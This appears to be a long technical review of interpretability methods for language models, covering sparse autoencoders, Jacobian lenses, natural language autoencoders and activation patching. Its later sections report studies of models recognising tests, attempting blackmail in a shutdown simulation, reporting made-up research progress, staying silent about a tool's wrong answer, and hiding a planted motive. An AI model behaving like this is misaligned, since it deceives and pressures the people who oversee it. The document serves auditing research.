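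Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, helped test 248 of the remaining latents. It guessed what each latent detected, then wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. These criteria are strict, and it would help to know how latents with well-established meanings do on the same test. The result also doesn't rule out that models represent reasoning across many latents at once.

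Sparsity itself may favour cue words. In the earlier one-latent example, the L1 penalty subtracted 0.2 from every value. Suppose a reasoning text produces a cue of strength 1 along one direction, while the rest of its reasoning signal has the same total length but is spread over 100 perpendicular directions at 0.1 each. The penalty reduces the cue to 0.8 and the other 100 values to zero. Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this for an idealised decoder.

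### Splitting and absorption

A latent's meaning also depends on what else is in the dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) traced how a broad latent for inputs beginning with "a" splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent was active on 96% of the inputs beginning with "ab", 88% of those with "ap" and 99% of those with "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, "ab", "ap" and "as" had separate latents, and the closest thing to a general "a" latent was active on only 24%, 34% and 39% of those inputs, respectively.

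These gaps in a seemingly general latent are characteristic of absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. For example, a dictionary may have one latent for words that start with "L" and another for the token "lion". The first latent should also activate on "lion", but often doesn't, because the "lion" latent's direction already includes the "starts with L" component.

Training for sparsity favors this arrangement. Suppose "lion" and "starts with L" have perpendicular directions and both have strength 1. Representing them separately takes two active latents and an L1 penalty proportional to 2. A single latent along their sum reconstructs the activation equally well with a value of only √2 ≈ 1.41. But someone who monitors the "starts with L" latent will miss lions, and they won't discover this by looking at the passages where it is active.

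### Different seeds and different sizes

If an SAE found the model's own features, training it again from different random starting weights should give roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize overall similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity between the two latents was at least 0.7 for both their encoder and decoder directions.

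Only 42% of the roughly 33,000 latents in a dictionary for a small Pythia model passed, and 30% of the 131,000 latents passed in one for Llama 3 8B. After nine training runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other dictionaries.

Some of the unmatched latents had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was active on short fragments inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who trained only that other SAE might never have found the first latent.

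Overlap increased with longer training, decreased with larger dictionaries, and was higher for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2 found over 90% overlap.

Later work suggests that the unstable latents matter less than their number implies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. They used a looser test that compares only decoder directions, and found that a latent had, on average, about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

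Removing the stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio meant to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones are active. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. So the SAEs differ at least partly in how they divide a region they all cover.

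Changing the dictionary's size raises a similar problem. Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that no size gives the canonical set of units. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that it could split latents into more specific ones. Peng and colleagues give an example of a unit in one dictionary that is a mixture of units in another. A latent in their dictionary of 4,096 latents was active on mentions of "transform" and also on a question about Autobots, the robots in the Transformers films. They could write its direction as a sum of latents from a dictionary of 131,072, including ones for the word "transform", the film franchise, electrical transformers and the general idea of change.

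### Circles and structured errors

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction, whatever the dictionary size. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. After a ReLU, a latent that points at Monday has an activation of 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and zero on the other days. An SAE could cover the circle with seven such latents, but a reader would see seven separate concepts without their order, even if the model counts forward from Friday by moving around the circle.

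Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds might divide a curved shape differently. Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are compatible with ordinary directions, because latents whose values rise and fall together can trace out a curve. In their dictionaries, small groups of latents did this for dates and colour codes. If they are right, the sum-of-directions picture still holds, but understanding the concept would require interpreting the group as a whole.

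The part of an activation that an SAE fails to rebuild also has structure, so researchers can't safely ignore it as they could random noise. In the earlier example with two active features 120 degrees apart, the SAE returned half of the activation, so the error pointed in the same direction as the activation. Engels and colleagues found something similar in real models, where a linear function of the activation could predict much of the SAE's error. Errors can also contain whole features. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, nearly all the rare features had no matching latent, so whatever the SAE failed to rebuild from them ended up in the error. An explanation that uses only the latents would leave these features out.

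### The case that dictionaries converge

Peng and colleagues offer a more optimistic account of splitting and instability. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K "atoms" from a fixed list of M, and that the strengths of the atoms can be recovered from the activation. They prove that if inputs combine the atoms in enough different ways, any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly must use at least K entries for some inputs. If that dictionary has fewer than M entries in total, it must use at least 2K for some inputs.

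In their example, someone sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own. That takes the combined word plus another word for "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better.

Real dictionaries are smaller than the full list and only approximate the activations. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common ones. A dictionary of m latents with suitable sparsity and near-optimal reconstruction contains a close match for every atom with

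pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If atom i has a share proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition holds for i up to about √(m/C). Even with C = 1, a dictionary of 10,000 latents is guaranteed to contain only the 100 most common atoms, and a dictionary of a million only the 1,000 most common. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger fraction of the atoms.

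The theory makes predictions that conflict with the usual view of SAEs. Peng and colleagues tested them by training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variance.

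The theory also predicts that broad latents lost to splitting will return as the dictionary grows. An SAE with one latent for pets learns "pet". With two, it does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". Latents for the letter "a" followed this pattern. In the largest dictionary, a general "a" latent was active on 95% of the "ab" inputs, 93% of the "ap" inputs and 98% of the "as" inputs, alongside separate latents for each pair of letters. The dip at medium sizes disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents per input as the largest ones, which suggests that too tight a limit on active latents causes much of the splitting.

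This account fits several of the earlier findings. Rare latents tend to be unstable, and the SAEs trained on synthetic data recovered the most frequent features first. But the account doesn't explain why three of the four SAE designs tested on synthetic data recovered almost nothing when all features were equally common. The theorem doesn't apply in that case, because these SAEs left a third of the variance unexplained when a dictionary of the right size could have reconstructed the activations perfectly. SAEs trained on real language models also leave a good deal of variance unexplained, and nobody knows how close they are to the best possible dictionary.

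Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream of language models as a natural next test. Agreement in embedding models may not imply agreement there, because an embedding model's output summarises a finished text, while a residual stream also carries intermediate results that later layers use to predict the next token. Peng and colleagues' largest dictionary is also far smaller than the one Templeton and colleagues trained, which has 34 million latents. Even if the theory holds for language models, dictionaries will find common concepts first, and any plans a model has to deceive its developers could be among the last they find.

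### Removing one latent at a time

Agreement between dictionaries shows that a direction is a reproducible part of the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. Latents for a single word are the easiest to check because their expected effect is fairly clear. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtracted one such latent's contribution from the activation wherever the latent was active and measured the change in the logit of its token. They compared this change with the effect of removing other latents of similar strength.

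Removing the single-token latents lowered their tokens' logits significantly more in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, but the average effects were often small. For Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope SAEs, the logit fell by 0.02 in the earliest quarter of the layers and by 0.26 in the last quarter. If other logits stay the same, a fall of 0.26 cuts the odds of the token by about 23%. Removing latents in early layers had more effect on the layers in between. So the latents contribute to predicting their tokens, but calling most of them necessary would overstate their effect.

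The effects also depended on the SAE. After the removal, 96% to 98% of the tokens stayed within about twice their original rank with *Llama Scope* SAEs, compared with 62% to 71% with Gemma Scope SAEs on the two Gemma 2 models. The Llama Scope SAEs were trained on different language models, so this gap may not be due to the SAEs alone. But two families of SAEs trained on the same Gemma models also differed in how much removing a latent for the same token affected later layers. A causal result for a "Texas" latent in one SAE therefore needs to be checked again before it is applied to a "Texas" latent in another.

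For more complex behaviours, researchers first have to choose which latents to test, and they usually pick those whose values correlate with the behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that a latent ranked highly in this way can have little effect on the model's output. Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". One statistical method selected 39 latents for this kind of task. Removing the top-ranked one barely changed the probability, whereas removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

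In the earlier network that adds three numbers, a probe could read values that the output didn't depend on. Correlations can't show that a value is unused if it always changes together with one the model uses. Splitting and absorption can cause this problem by spreading a concept over latents that tend to be active together.

A model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in an activation, don't depend on the two values diverging in the data. Guo and colleagues compared gradient predictions with linear probes for single-latent removals in four language models. Among removals that had any effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, and probes in 17% to 35%. The probes scored below the 50% expected by chance partly because they read only the last token. They predicted no change for latents active only earlier in the prompt, which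 Guo and colleagues counted as misses.

Latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on new prompts than those chosen by correlation or by probe. Gradient estimates of a latent's effect hold for modest changes, but when Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's highest observed value, the actual effect differed from the estimate by more than half in most cases.

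## Reading activations as words with lenses and natural language autoencoders

The latents of an SAE have no names until someone describes them, and the descriptions can be wrong. Lenses skip this step by using the model's own vocabulary as the list of concepts, so each direction already has a word. Natural language autoencoders turn an activation into a few paragraphs of English. Both outputs are easy to read, but they can misdescribe the activation or name a concept that doesn't affect the model's answer.

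### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which the writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix, W_U, to an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)).

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. This works reasonably well in late layers but often gives nonsense in early ones, because a concept's direction can change from layer to layer and W_U matches only the directions used in the last layer.

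For example, suppose an early layer represents "spider" along the first of two axes and the final layer represents it along the second. W_U maps the first axis to "been" and the second to "spider". Ignoring normalisation, an early activation of (3, 0) gives a logit of 3 for "been" and 0 for "spider". If we knew that the layers in between turn (3, 0) into (0.6, 2.7), we could apply that change before W_U, and "spider" would get the higher logit.

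Later lenses estimate this change in different ways. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) trains a correction for each layer so that the decoded prediction comes close to the model's final output. This works well for following a prediction as it develops, but it can skip intermediate steps. If "spider" in the middle layers reliably leads to "eight" at the end, the correction will learn to turn "spider" into "eight".

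Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced this training with an estimate of cause and effect. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from how much each number in the final residual stream changes when each number in an earlier activation changes slightly. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. For layer ℓ, they computed

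J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

where E stands for the average over source positions t, over the same and all later positions t′, and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text. The readout is

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

With the identity matrix in place of J_ℓ, this is the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency to output a word from the use of a concept in one context. Suppose that strengthening a "spider" direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.3 on every prompt, and raises the logit of "eight" by 0.9 only on the one prompt in 1,000 that asks about legs. If we looked at just that prompt, the direction would seem to mean "eight". Averaged over all the prompts, its effect on "spider" is still 0.3, but its effect on "eight" is only 0.0009.

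Including later positions also matters. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that looks up "basketball" when it reads "Michael Jordan", although the word is unlikely to come next. He also notes that in Gurnee and colleagues' tests, versions of the lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

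*J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on a 34-layer Gemma 3 model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens showed "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it at the top.

### Swapping and removing words

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token, which Gurnee and colleagues call a J-lens vector. A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so these vectors may span the whole space. The J-space is therefore limited to weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights.

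In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, and they explained at most 10% of the variance in activations. The number of active vectors can be higher than the number of separate ideas the model holds. When it read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them showed up in the lens at any point, and only one or two within a single layer.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses these words by swapping two of them. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", they estimated how strongly the activation pointed along "spider" and along "ant", then exchanged the two values and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6".

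Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. One might suspect that the "spider" vector simply overlaps with the "8" vector. In that case, swapping the intermediate word and swapping the answer should work at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier. (In Nanda's replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts, so the separation may be less clean in other models.)

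The J-space also seems to matter more than its share of the variance suggests. For 90 prompts, the researchers found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that imply it. They split this direction into a J-space part, with roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping only the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space values at their original levels, the success rate fell to 6%.

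Only some tasks depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, over the widest band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to near zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification.

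The swaps are less reliable as a general editing tool. One test replaced one word with another, such as "France" with "China", on prompts that asked for different facts about the original word. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved words that the lens had shown only weakly before the swap.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available for speech and reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory, accept many of the parallels in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. But they point out that activity in the brain's workspace sustains itself through feedback loops, which are largely absent in the language model.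 They also want stronger evidence that concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way. The experiments equally support a more modest interpretation, that the model keeps some intermediate results in a format that many later computations can use.

### Signs that a model recognises a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and it may not mention this in its written reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such recognition in a simulation where Sonnet 4.5 reads emails about an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and "leverage" and fragments of "blackmail" as the model read about the affair.

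They then removed the J-lens directions for about 30 words and word fragments of this second kind and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%), up from none. In most runs it still refused, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was at most part of the reason for its good behaviour.

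It is less clear whether silent recognition caused the difference. Removing the directions for "fake" and "scenario" also makes the model less likely to write those words, and what it writes in its reasoning affects what it does next. Nanda makes this objection and suspects that banning the words from the output would also have reduced the model's remarks about being tested. Some effect on blackmail probably remains, but these numbers don't measure how much of it comes from silent recognition.

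In another case, an automated auditor gave Opus 4.5 invented search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress instead. When applied to the model's activations on the search results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model had taken the results for a prompt injection, meaning text planted to manipulate it. Nanda had not thought of this explanation on first reading, and considers the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them.

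### Where lenses fail, and two revisions

The vocabulary limits what the J-lens can name. "Prompt injection" comes out as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three are related. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the approach to phrases by deriving a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and comparing it with the activation, but the method needs to be given the candidates.

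The lens also works better in some layers than in others. For Sonnet 4.5, its readouts were most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. Later readouts mostly showed the next token, and earlier ones were noisy, perhaps because the early layers contain few concepts that the model could put into words, or because the lens fails to read them.

The R-lens gives some evidence that the J-lens itself causes at least part of the noise in early layers. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* keeps the J-lens formula but changes how gradients pass backwards through normalisation and MLP layers, to stop errors from building up. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, and the J-lens only at layer 14. On 30 similar questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate word usually reduced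 accuracy far more than removing the J-lens direction. But on the smallest models tested, the R-lens found intermediate words no better than the J-lens did.

Noise may also come from the averaging. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small fraction of position pairs contains most of the Jacobian's magnitude, and treats the rest as noise. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*) groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the groups with poor readouts. The J++ lens also includes the R-lens changes, and in preliminary tests it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either predecessor.

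The J-lens works better on some models than on others. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that it did worse than the logit lens at ranking the correct answer in all 11 layers, even when fitted on 150 text sequences instead of 30. Too few sequences is probably not the main problem, because Nanda reports that lenses fitted on ten prompts were almost as good as those fitted on 1,000. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, and Nanda's group reproduced several of the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. But anyone who fits a lens to a new model should first check it on questions with known intermediate steps.

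### Training a model to describe activations

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation in free text rather than as a list of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) build an NLA from two modified copies of the language model they are studying.

- **The verbaliser** receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. The activation takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt, and the verbaliser writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
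- **The reconstructor** contains only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the explanation, without the activation or the original text, and outputs a vector.

The better the reconstructed vector matches the original activation, the more information the explanation must contain. An SAE also compresses and reconstructs activations, but a natural language autoencoder uses English text as the intermediate representation.

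If both parts start as copies of the model, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a model would need to keep track of at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After the warm start, the two parts together already explain about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in activations, but the descriptions they were trained on are Claude's guesses from the text.

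Reinforcement learning then rewards explanations that lead to good reconstructions. If z is an explanation of activation h, the reward is essentially

r = −‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

For each activation, the verbaliser writes several explanations. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the recipe to Qwen3-8B, uses eight. Suppose three explanations lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their rewards are −0.2, −0.3 and −0.4, with an average of −0.3, so training makes the first explanation more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor trains on the same explanations, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to ordinary language.

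After training, the NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. This score doesn't measure whether the text is true, and the two copies could have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, and then reconstructed the activations from the altered text. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructions seem to depend mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

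### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

The reconstructor also lets researchers test an explanation by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

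They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation and left the rest as it was. The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into two vectors, ĥ_orig and ĥ_edit. The researchers took the difference Δ = ĥ_edit − ĥ_orig, rescaled it and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖.

With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other also cancels any errors the two share.

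When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines became incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most at another layer.

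Adding "mouse" might make the model more likely to say "mouse" whether or not it had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. When the researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers were penalized instead of rewarded, the resulting vector made odd answers much more common. The edit didn't name a number, so this is better evidence that the explanation captured something the model used. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

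### What the audits found

Anthropic used NLAs while testing Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA explanations repeatedly mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples.

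In another case, a tool returned 492 for a calculation whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how features affect each other on one prompt, supported this. Words related to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

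NLAs also suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than its written output showed. In a run of the blackmail scenario where the model never mentioned a test, an NLA explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this more broadly by taking 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagging the transcript if at least one token's explanation referred to an evaluation. It flagged 16% of transcripts in a test for destructive coding, 26% on a standard coding benchmark, and less than 1% of ordinary conversations from users who had allowed their data to be used for training.

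These percentages do not measure how often the model believes it is in a test. If explanations were independent, a reference in only 0.6% of them would flag 26% of transcripts. The comparison between tests and ordinary use is more informative. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from recognising a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but that state need not be a belief about being tested. A representation of exam-like wording, for example, would also weaken when someone rewrites an exam question as a casual request.

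Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran an auditing benchmark, in which an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA's training data didn't mention the motive, but both of its parts started as copies of the misaligned model, so they may have carried over information about it.

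The result depended on the set-up. An NLA at a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the motive, but one two-thirds of the way through didn't. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all of the training data, but not that of agents limited to the pretraining data. Those agents quickly found the documents that had introduced the motive. The J-lens picked up a trace of the same motive with much less computation. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top words even on unrelated prompts, whereas the logit lens showed neither.

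An auditor may have to use an NLA on a fine-tuned copy of the model it was trained for. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tried this on 12 models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions, but the word could sometimes have been guessed from the hints alone, so the NLA may not have needed access to a hidden thought. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) instead described the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations, and recovered the word for most models.

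### Confabulation

NLA explanations often contain false statements. The explanation in the rabbit experiment quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Such errors are easy to catch by checking the prompt. False claims about the model's reasoning matter most for safety, but nobody can check those against the prompt.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that checkable claims about the general topic were more often true than those about names, quotations and other details. For example, one explanation for a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly level throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

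This is possible because a false detail can still help the reconstructor. For example, naming the wrong Korean source moves the vector towards Korean history. In line with this, deleting false but relevant claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting irrelevant ones, and deleting true claims damaged it most. The differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the user is writing in Spanish. Researchers train them on examples with known answers, and can then ask about a specific concern that an NLA's summary might leave out. But the question itself suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the questions, their oracles' scores changed by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently invented a story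 about memorable brand names. Starting an oracle's training from a trained NLA helped, but first training the model to reproduce the preceding text was simpler and often worked about as well.

### Why a readout is not a circuit

An NLA can express relations that a lens cannot. For example, it can write that the user seems to be a Russian speaker writing in English, where the J-lens might show "Russian", "user" and "English". NLAs may also pick up information that the model stores in a nonlinear form, which SAEs and lenses would miss. But the J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per readout, and each word corresponds to a direction that researchers can swap or remove. With an NLA, researchers cannot tell which part of the activation led to a given sentence, and the verbaliser may add inferences that are not in the activation. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so describing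 every position in a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens.

Both methods can also miss whatever the model can't put into words. For example, a model with a backdoor may be unable to name the phrase that triggers it. An SAE doesn't need the model to put a concept into words, but it may lack a latent for the trigger.

Even a correct description of an activation doesn't explain the model's computation. On the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the J-lens showed 21 rising to the top of its ranking about 71% of the way through Opus 4.5, then 42 at about 79%, and finally 49. This is good evidence of the order in which the model reaches its intermediate results. But it doesn't show which attention heads bring the numbers together, which neurons double 21, or whether another route produces 42 at the same time. Swapping 21 for another number would test whether later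 layers use it, but wouldn't show how. An NLA reads a single layer, so it gives even less information about the steps in between. Researchers have to intervene on the heads, MLPs and connections themselves to find those steps.

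## Activation patching and what a swapped activation shows

Activation patching is a standard way to find the components that carry "Texas" from one place to the next. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy one component's value from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. The component can be the residual stream at one layer and position, an attention head, an MLP, or a single neuron or SAE latent.

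### Swapping one head on the Dallas prompt

Suppose the clean prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the counterfactual prompt has "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", so that the right answer becomes "Sacramento". The metric is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento". *PatchLens* (2026) describes the experiment as two prompts and three passes through the model. With invented numbers, they might go like this:

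1. Run the clean prompt and save the activations. The logit difference is 4.
2. Run the counterfactual prompt. The difference is −2.
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but replace the output of one attention head at "is" with its saved value from the clean run. Later layers compute as usual from there. The difference is now 2.5.

The share restored is (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 75%. Researchers usually repeat the third pass for every head, layer and position to map where patching matters.

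A score of 75% means that the head's output contains something that differs between the two prompts and that later layers can use. The score is not the head's share of the computation, so the scores of different heads need not add up to 100%.

The counterfactual prompt determines what the experiment can find. When both prompts ask for a capital, a head that only carries "capital" has roughly the same activation in both runs and scores about zero, even if the model couldn't answer without it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates the parts that track the language.

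A second pair of prompts can narrow down what the head carries. We can copy its value from the Dallas prompt into a run on "the largest city of the state containing Oakland is". The answer should move towards "Austin" if the head carries "Austin", and towards "Houston" if it carries "Texas".

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The Dallas example is a case of denoising, which copies a clean value into the counterfactual run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a counterfactual value into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

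These two tests can give opposite results. Suppose two heads, A and B, can each bring "Texas" to the last position, and the model answers "Austin" if at least one of them does (an OR). Breaking A in the clean run changes nothing, because B still works, but restoring A in the counterfactual run brings back "Austin". If the model instead needs both heads (an AND), it loses the answer when either one is broken, but restoring one does nothing while the other still has its counterfactual value.

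| Circuit | Break one head in the clean run | Restore one head in the counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | Nothing changes | Answer fully restored |
| A AND B | Answer lost | Nothing changes |

A researcher who only breaks components one at a time will miss backups, and one who only restores them one at a time will miss parts that work jointly.

Restoring a layer's clean value can also bring back the answer when that layer only passes information on. A clean value copied from layer 20, for example, was computed from clean values in all the layers before it. At the extreme, restoring the final residual stream at the last position always restores the clean output completely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat a successful restoration as evidence of a cross-section of the circuit, which can leave out everything upstream.

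### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Noising is also called resample ablation, because the replacement value comes from another input. Zero and mean ablation can change an activation by different amounts. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on the Dallas prompt, 4 on the Oakland prompt and 5 on average. Zero ablation lowers it by 6, mean ablation by 1 and resample ablation by 2. If later layers rely on a value of around 5 on every prompt, zero ablation will do damage unrelated to Dallas.

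Mean ablation keeps this constant part and removes what varies. But the average can also be a value the component never produces, such as 5 for a neuron that is always either 0 or 10. Resample ablation uses a value the component produces on another prompt, but the result depends on which prompt is chosen, so researchers have to average the results over several prompts.

The choice of texts used for the average also matters. If researchers studying how a model picks between two names averaged a head's output over sentences in which one name appears twice, the average would still contain the information that some name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs for the task.

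### Patching a single path

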